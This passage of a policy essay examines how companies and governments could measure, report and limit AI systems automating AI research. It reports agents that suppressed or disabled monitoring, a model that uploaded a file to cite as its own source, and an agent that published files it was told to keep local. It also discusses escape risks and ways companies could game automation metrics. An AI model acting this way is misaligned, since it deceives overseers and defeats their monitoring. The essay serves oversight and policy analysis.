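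Critics already have an example of a safety measure that also helps a leading company. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic announced in June that it had made Claude less effective at helping with frontier model development, such as building systems for pretraining, because recent models can accelerate their own development. But its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard responded that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should make sure its own organisation can't use that model. His criticism is reasonable because Anthropic's restriction holds back other developers while its own staff continue to use Claude for research.

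OpenAI says international standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that developers of open and closed models, academics and independent experts should all have a say. This is only a statement of intent, from a company with an interest in protecting its lead. Two design choices would do more to prevent unfairness. The rules could apply only to frontier models, as OpenAI proposes, which would spare small companies the cost of complying. They could also cover internal deployment, so that a leading company couldn't restrict customers' access to abilities it uses freely itself.

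Restraint might also let a country that ignores the rules take the lead. OpenAI wants to build on the work of AI safety institutes in ten countries, which don't include China. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. In Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, the company warns that failing to lead may weaken the networks that the United States and its allies already have. This argument may persuade American senators, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to stay out.

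Sam Altman replies that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The comparison is with the nuclear arms race, but SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas they have little view into the data centres where companies train frontier models.

OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches both to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. The second carries a much greater risk of falling behind. A developer that measures its progress in an agreed way, or reports an incident, gives up little of its lead, so other countries could start with measurement and reporting even if China stays out. If American developers accepted a limit on capabilities and Chinese developers didn't, the Americans would be slowing down while a rival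 raced (the top right corner of the payoff table).

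## Which rules and agreements already apply?

Frontier developers have set limits for themselves, and several governments have passed laws on the most capable models. The laws in the European Union, California and New York don't restrict how much research a company can hand over to AI. They may still matter for recursive self-improvement, depending on whether they cover models that companies use internally to build other models, what triggers a duty to act, and who can enforce that duty. The same questions apply to company policies and to agreements between governments.

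### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. A model would meet this threshold if it were a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brought about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

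At Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for such a model. The requirements at High are much less strict. For self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, whereas a model at High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI can use it on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI does require a report on misalignment safeguards for every model that reaches High in any category. Security controls make a model harder to steal or tamper with, but they don't help if the model does most of the company's research and gets some of it wrong.

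Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, requires a much smaller speed-up than OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the fivefold pace, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. At Anthropic's twofold pace, it would take ten weeks. A company moving at that speed, mainly because of AI, could have reached Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's.

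The fivefold test would also give a late warning. If OpenAI needed three months of data to confirm that the pace would last, it would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it stopped. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one. But as the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues, the framework doesn't explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's systems, which already beat people at some narrow tasks.

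The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has already substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework gives no figure for "substantially". Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level, but that was a year ago.

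Anthropic's November statement to investors is the closest any company has come to declaring that it has reached a threshold for AI research. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any model has reached either of its self-improvement thresholds.

How a company handles doubt can matter as much as the wording of its threshold. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. Under OpenAI's more cautious approach, the same evidence might well have counted as crossing it.

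Only the companies can enforce these policies. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the same forum post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card without an external evaluator. Three outside organisations, including the American and British government institutes, had tested the model's cyber abilities.

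### A threshold in practice

Cybersecurity provides the only example so far of what OpenAI does when a model reaches Critical. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the attack didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune, 2026). In August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

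This didn't necessarily break the rule about halting development, because the rule applies only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The prospect of reaching the threshold also led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks in August and to add new monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of that monitoring at about 20% of compute.

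OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached Critical and which safeguards were good enough. If a model reached Critical for self-improvement, the company would face the same two decisions about a system that was speeding up OpenAI's research, and it would have far more to lose by stopping. The wording of the threshold may also change, since Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

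OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules for the training stage. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

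OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different safeguards for different stages. During research, the company runs models in isolated environments called sandboxes. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. These are the right stages to cover for RSI, but the company can still change its own practices. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks company frameworks may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

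### What the laws cover

| Law | AI used inside the company | What triggers duties | Who enforces it, and the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly covered | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Covered as a source of catastrophic risk | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for most duties | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
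| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered on similar terms | Similar to California | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model above the compute threshold has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, deals more directly with RSI. It lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess, with self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes.

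It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret a law, also exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

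A regulator could reasonably argue that writing the training code for next year's product is essential for providing that product, since the product would not exist without the code. The company could reply that people could have written the code instead, or that the same reasoning would cover almost every internal tool it has. This matters for internal models like those in METR's study of Anthropic, because a company can use its best model in research for months before releasing it and may never release some models at all.

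California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer about internal use. A large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by an AI model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The law covers what happens inside the company, but it regulates the risk of disasters rather than the acceleration of research. If a developer's agents took over nearly all of its research without causing an incident, the developer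 would have to consider whether this created a catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have to tell the state how much of the research it had automated.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. It has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the middle tier has roughly the impact of an expert who carries out complex, sustained tasks, and it can also reliably evade detection. A model could do a great deal of AI research but fall short of this tier because it cannot reliably evade detection. OpenAI's separate self-improvement thresholds fill part of this gap, but they are company policy.

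New York's law closely follows California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

All three laws depend on training compute, a measure poorly suited to RSI. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. The leading companies will probably stay above both thresholds because they keep training larger models. But the better AI gets at finding efficient training methods, the sooner other developers could match today's most capable models without triggering any duty.

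The penalties also differ. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that expects to gain a decisive lead, although few companies want the publicity of an attorney general's lawsuit.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both kinds of claim existed long before SB 53, and neither is specific to AI.

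The suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, including an unreleased one. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If Bonta wins, ordinary law will apply to some of what developers do before releasing a model, regardless of how much compute they used to train it.

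According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Some of the allegations are more directly relevant to automated research than the break-in. Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The claims have not yet been tested in court.

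Lawsuits have two drawbacks as a way to govern RSI. They usually follow an incident, which would be too late if a system had permanently escaped human control. They may also lead developers to publish less about what their agents do, because Bonta is using OpenAI's own reports as evidence against it. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet.

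### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, so a federal limit on the pace of research looks unlikely while he is president.

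The accord has nevertheless helped outsiders see more of what happens inside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI says support its commitments under the accord. Depending on the project, the evaluators can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and talk to the researchers responsible.

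Apollo will study whether models, including some that OpenAI hasn't released, could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

This access goes deeper than California's or New York's law requires, and the evaluators will see models at the stage that matters most for RSI. But OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily, and none of the projects ITPro describes would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The evaluators might find that a research agent behaves well without learning whether it has brought OpenAI closer to its self-improvement thresholds.

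### Technical standards

The existing formal standards for AI are very general. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. An auditor can certify that a company has suitable procedures, but the standard doesn't specify a level of research automation at which the company must slow down or tell anyone.

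NIST, the American government's standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It advises organisations to keep the ability to shut a system down, and to stop development safely if the risks become unacceptable. The National Law Review argues that this approach works only if people understand the system, tests predict how it will behave, and someone can intervene in time. Recursive self-improvement weakens the last condition because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

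A rule on this point would be fairly easy to add. For example, a standard could require a named person to approve each new generation before an AI system starts building it. But their approval would add very little if they approved whatever the agents recommended.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped found. The foundation plans to turn international standards and other frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors. If it succeeds, an assessor in one country could rely on evidence from another. That would help address OpenAI's complaint about fragmented rules, but assessors could still check only what the underlying standards cover.

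### Agreements between governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that work on AI testing, including those of the United States, Britain and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members work on common testing methods, but the network can't impose duties on developers, and China isn't a member.

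Much of the institutes' testing also depends on companies' cooperation. OpenAI has testing partnerships with the American and British institutes, and reports that their work led to improvements in its systems. That is a good reason for companies to cooperate, but voluntary partnerships don't give an institute any power over a company that refuses.

China and the United States announced a dialogue in September 2026, which the American government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. Neither binds companies, but they could help each government learn of accidents in the other country. Automated research would be harder to detect this way, because a laboratory could automate most of its work without having an accident.

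Britain's prime minister wants to use the country's G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 includes both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report of the plan in September. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) confirmed it on 30 November and calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

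In his announcement, Burnham explicitly addressed RSI, warning that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to him from the AI Security Institute, which judged that the prospect of RSI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this remains "highly uncertain". It also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

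The compact would have four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The first three could apply to AI research inside a company, but the announcement doesn't specify how much automation would trigger a duty or who would enforce it.

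The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under its security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This could help protect the buildings where AI research happens, but it wouldn't regulate the research.

The G20 works by consensus, so any compact would need the agreement of both the United States and China, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. American companies have already voluntarily accepted measures like the guardrails on transparency and independent checks, so Trump might agree to those guardrails more readily than to a limit on the pace of research. Burnham hopes to secure the agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as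 Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), but he has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act.

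## What should be measured and reported?

No law yet requires a frontier developer to report how much of its research it has automated, or how much faster its research has become. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. OpenAI and several research groups have suggested some. The harder task is to define them so that companies count the same things and can't improve their figures by relabelling their work.

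### What OpenAI proposed in September

In its proposal of 21 September 2026, OpenAI writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". Governments would need evidence to judge whether it can. OpenAI hopes that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

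Constantin describes three areas the standards could cover. Companies would use common measures of their progress towards recursive self-improvement and of how much autonomous research they do. Oversight standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. Companies would also classify, track and report incidents in the same way, with common severity levels. InfoCom adds that OpenAI wants secure channels through which governments and the operators of critical infrastructure can warn each other about vulnerabilities and threats.

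The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, would lead the work with national industry bodies and build on the safety institutes of other countries. The standards would cover frontier models, which OpenAI proposes to identify by capability benchmarks. Benchmarks suit RSI better than the compute thresholds in current laws, because a model would still count if agents had reduced the compute needed to train it. But a dispute over a benchmark score, like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, could then decide whether the standards apply.

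OpenAI does not intend these standards for licensing or approving models, and governments could decline them. Meanwhile, OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support".

The company had asked for more within the United States in a blueprint for a federal law, which it published earlier in 2026 and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in detail. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but not block a release. It would also "treat RSI as an urgent priority" and develop standards for independent assessments so that policymakers could follow progress towards RSI. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

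Mowshowitz likes much of the blueprint but asks what would happen if an evaluation came back "flashing red". He expects that the government would act anyway and that the companies would respond without being ordered to. That is plausible for a model that can attack a power grid, but less likely for a gradual rise in research automation, where no single report looks like an emergency.

### The indicators

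Chan and colleagues want companies to report four main things to governments and outside auditors: how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. The first two would help governments detect an intelligence explosion as it started. The spending figures would help governments estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, and so judge beforehand whether an explosion is likely.

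A single spending figure isn't enough for this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, propose 14 measures, including the capital share of research spending:

capital share = 100 × compute costs for research / total research spending.

The capital share should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company does a bigger training run. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on research, including $100 million on staff. The first spends $850 million on experiments and training and $50 million on running research agents. The second spends $500 million on experiments and training and $400 million on running agents. Both have a capital share of 90%, but the first spends half as much on agents as on staff, while the second spends four times as much. For this reason, the measures proposed in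 the September paper include separate figures for people, for experiments and for running the AI systems that do research.

To learn how AI influences high-stakes decisions, a company could add a short survey to the form that managers already sign before a large training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The answers would reveal influence that token counts don't measure. However, people may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey can't show whether the decisions were good.

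Two of the three reporting gaps that Sarma and colleagues identified for RAND in October overlap with this list. The share of research that AI automates is on both lists, and the compute used for AI-directed experiments is a narrower version of the spending figure. The third gap, how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, is the hardest to fill, but a company could start by recording who or what first suggested each change that ends up in a new model. Sarma and colleagues favour policies that work across a range of possible futures. Reporting is one such policy, since the figures would be useful whether progress accelerates or levels off.

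IFP, an American think tank, wants companies to share information on research automation with the public as well. It recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks and give CAISI at least $84 million a year. An agency without staff who can question the figures couldn't use the reports it collects.

### Writing a usable standard

An instruction to "report the share of research automated" leaves nearly all the measurement choices unspecified. The table shows one way to make the main choices for that indicator and for the research speed-up.

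| What the standard must fix | Share of research automated | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hours the work would take a skilled person without AI | Number of times a year that the compute needed for a fixed score halves |
| Sample | Tasks drawn at random from all research, including abandoned projects | The same hidden tests, at several sizes of training run, with unreleased models included |
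| Rater | People who didn't do the work, or a model checked against them | An outside body that runs the tests |
| Baseline | A fixed task list and fixed definitions of each level of automation | The company's own pace in a named year, such as 2024 |
| Frequency | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Outside audit | The auditor draws the sample and rates part of it again | The auditor checks training logs and repeats some small runs |

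Auditors need a large sample to detect small changes in the share of tasks that AI leads. If an auditor counts every task equally and finds that AI led 26% of 400 tasks, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a rise to 30% in the next quarter could easily be chance. With 2,000 tasks in each sample, the same rise would be clear evidence of a real change. Weighting the tasks by hours would usually require an even larger sample.

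A company that uses a model as its rater will eventually replace it with a newer one, which may give higher scores to the same work. The standard should require the new rater to score the old sample too. Suppose the old model put automation at 26% in August and the new one puts it at 34% in November. If the new model scores the August sample at 31%, automation rose by three percentage points rather than eight.

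Annual reports would be too infrequent. On Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Companies need a common rule for calculating the speed-up, because the same data can give different figures. Suppose the compute needed to reach a certain score fell from 100 units to 50 in the baseline year, and from 100 to 12.5 this year. The compute halved three times instead of once, so progress was three times as fast. But a company could also compare this year's eightfold gain with the earlier twofold gain and call progress four times as fast.

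Measured efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer and the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A company could therefore change the gain it reports by choosing the size of its test runs. The researchers also point out that a fixed score can take less compute to reach without the best achievable score rising, so a standard would need to measure top performance as well as efficiency.

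Companies need to measure research speedups against a fixed baseline. A company whose research gets 10% faster every quarter could truthfully report only a 10% speedup each time if it compared itself with the previous quarter, even though after two years its research would be more than twice as fast as at the start.

None of this separates AI's contribution from other causes, such as better chips or new staff. The cleanest method would be to compare teams working with and without AI, but that is expensive, and METR's trials suggest that many people would refuse to give up their tools. I therefore expect a workable standard to require a measurement of the total speed-up, but only an estimate of AI's contribution, with a stated range.

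### How good figures could hide a growing risk

Suppose a loose standard requires extra safeguards once AI leads 30% of a company's research tasks, counting the number of tasks rather than the hours spent on them. One company has 1,000 tasks, and AI leads 260 of them. A year later, better agents lead 400. If the managers split each of the other 600 tasks in two, the company has 1,600 tasks and AI leads 25% of them. The reported share has fallen from 26% to 25%, although agents lead over 50% more work than before.

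Counting hours would prevent this trick but not others. If a task counts as led by AI only when nobody intervenes, the company can move it to a lower level of automation by having someone click "approve" halfway through, even if that person has read nothing.

A company could also report honestly and still give little warning of faster progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the measured share of work that is automated. Under Amdahl's law, if the automated part takes almost no time, a rise from 26% to 28% increases the maximum speed-up by less than 3%, while a rise from 96% to 98% doubles it, from 25 times to 50. A standard should therefore require separate figures for each kind of work, so that changes in planning or in choosing experiments are visible.

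One researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* doubts that making red lines more precise can solve the problem, because a more concrete red line has less to do with the "abstract intelligence explosion risk" that worries people. That is a good argument against relying on one number but a weaker one against using several, since a company that games its automation share would also have to hide its spending on agents and the decisions it lets them make.

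### When should a person step in?

OpenAI's idea of triggering immediate human review requires a list of important actions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies keep permission lists, which record what agents may do and what approval they need. For example, an agent might be free to edit experimental code but need a person's approval to launch a large training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data. They warn that the written rules may not match practice, because managers can easily grant exceptions or approve requests without checking them.

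The triggers also have to flag few enough cases for people to review. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 21,000 actions by its agents. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take about 22 full-time staff, which a large company could afford. At the same rate, reading the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's other system flags every week would take more than 400.

A company can test whether its reviews work by telling an AI system to sabotage an experiment or manipulate a test result in a safe copy of its research environment, then counting how often the normal checks catch it. It can also track how many faults people later find in work that passed review. A permission list alone doesn't show how well the reviews work.

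### Incident reports

On 16 September, five days before it proposed international standards, OpenAI published its own scheme for disclosing misalignment incidents, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Gizmodo reports that the company had called it "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, after outside researchers drew attention to another case of its agents misbehaving online.

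According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI staff report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI aims to inform the public even before an investigation is finished. It disclosed six incidents along with this reporting scheme. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and then tried to cite that file as its source. In April 2026, a group of agents was supposed to work only with local files, but one of them put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

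Neither case seems to have done much damage, so a severity scale based only on harm would put both near the bottom. But the same behaviour could have been serious if the files had contained a model's parameters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record the actual and potential damage, how they detected the incident, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. These details would be a much better basis for common severity levels than harm alone.

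OpenAI took 11 months to disclose the October case, and its leaders still have a good deal of discretion over disclosure. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Some criteria could be very simple. For example, a company might have to report every case in which an agent accessed a network without permission or switched off a monitoring system, regardless of what its managers thought of the case.

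Even with identical criteria, incident counts would be misleading, because a company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents. Suppose company A reports 40 incidents and its checks catch 80% of planted sabotage, while company B reports 10 and catches 10%. If real incidents are as easy to detect as planted ones, A had about 50 and B about 100. Real ones may well be harder to detect, so both estimates are probably too low. Companies should still report their detection rates with their incidents, because otherwise the standard will give them an incentive to monitor less.

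### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who see only the finished report can't check most of these figures. Embedded evaluators could, because they would work inside the company with continuing access to its models and records. Dario Amodei called for them in September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to InfoCom. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other companies, and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

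An evaluator auditing the two indicators in the table would need a complete list of projects, since a sample of projects the company selected would prove very little. The evaluator would also need the agents' logs, the code history, records of who used which chips, and the company's unreleased models. Private conversations with staff would help show whether people read what they approve. Finally, the evaluator would need the right to publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

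Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided all of this. METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic, but with heavy redactions and without the planned check on compute. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations cover alignment and monitoring rather than research speed. In late September, InfoCom reported that the industry had still not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

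METR works with both companies, so it could run the same staff survey and efficiency tests at each. The results would be more comparable than anything the companies have published. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require evaluations by accredited private auditors or government bodies. A regulator could then assign the evaluators, and a company could not simply drop an awkward part of the review.

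### What can stay secret?

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A breakdown of compute would show competitors which kinds of research a company is prioritizing, and many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. A detailed permission list or incident report could show an attacker where the safeguards are weak. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate compute use and high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, the capital share as moderately sensitive, and staff surveys as slightly sensitive.

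For the sensitive measures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. With so few companies, totals protect confidentiality less than they seem to. If three developers publish an average speed-up of 1.6, one whose own speed-up is 2 can work out that the other two average 1.4. An average can also hide the company that matters most. If four developers have speed-ups of 1.1 and a fifth has 3, the average is about 1.5, which would worry few people.

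Governments should therefore see each company's figures, even if the public sees only ranges. But too much secrecy has risks too. Dean Ball, commenting on OpenAI's federal blueprint, warned that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice, and preferred a civilian agency that does most of its testing in the open. Outsiders also need to be able to repeat published measurements. OpenAI has published scores for how well its models predict text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

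A sensible division would be to publish the totals, the methods and the auditor's conclusion, and give the details only to the auditor and the government. Some companies might still keep a project off the auditor's list. Both IFP and OpenAI's blueprint propose protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that the list is incomplete.

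## What limits have been proposed, and could they be checked?

Better reporting would show governments how fast AI research is moving, but it wouldn't slow it. Scientists, company leaders and members of Congress have proposed limits that would. They disagree about whether to restrict AI's freedom to improve AI without a person's approval, the capability of the models, or the speed at which one generation follows another. The choice affects how easily a rival could check whether a company or country was complying.

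### Human approval

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, proposed a red line against AI systems that can improve themselves or each other unless people explicitly approve the improvement and help to make it. The scientists came from several countries and included winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

The hard part is deciding what a person has to approve. The researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine started its search and chose the test, but didn't approve each change to its code. If starting the search counts as approval, they complied with the red line, and so would a company that started a search and let it run for a year. If every change needs approval, ordinary experiments become impractical. The agents in Karpathy's autoresearch made 110 changes in 12 hours, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need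 more than 18 hours to check them.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a workshop, tries to make the red line more practical. Its contributors include researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China and members of Western safety organisations, so the idea has at least some expert support in both China and the West. The paper proposes four safeguards, two for each of two thresholds.

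A company reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its research and engineering. By then, staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and they shouldn't rely on AI to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. The company should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

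The second threshold is the point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little compute and few people. By then, companies should be promptly telling their home governments about any catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security good enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model, and to stop the model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

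Some companies may already have passed the first threshold. A company passes it if giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers, which is roughly when agents more than double what each person gets done. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, about 2.5 times, exceeds this threshold, but the median answers in METR's survey of technical workers, between 1.4 and 2 times, do not.

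Nothing would happen automatically if a company crossed one of the thresholds, which the contributors describe as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The four safeguards don't limit development either, so a company could adopt them all and still automate as much of its research as it liked. They would, however, make approval more meaningful, because a manager who doesn't understand how the company trained one model can't give informed consent to the next.

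Some American legislators want a simpler rule, a ban. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

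A ban doesn't require deciding what counts as approval, but it still requires a definition of self-improvement. A broad ban would cover AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini and much routine programming. A ban on only fully autonomous RSI would not cover any research known today, and by the time it applied, there might be no person in the process to enforce it on.

### A limit on how well models predict text

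OpenAI has asked governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how AI development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, made the proposal in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that a company should slow down if it can't meet a bar otherwise, but he didn't say where the bars should be.

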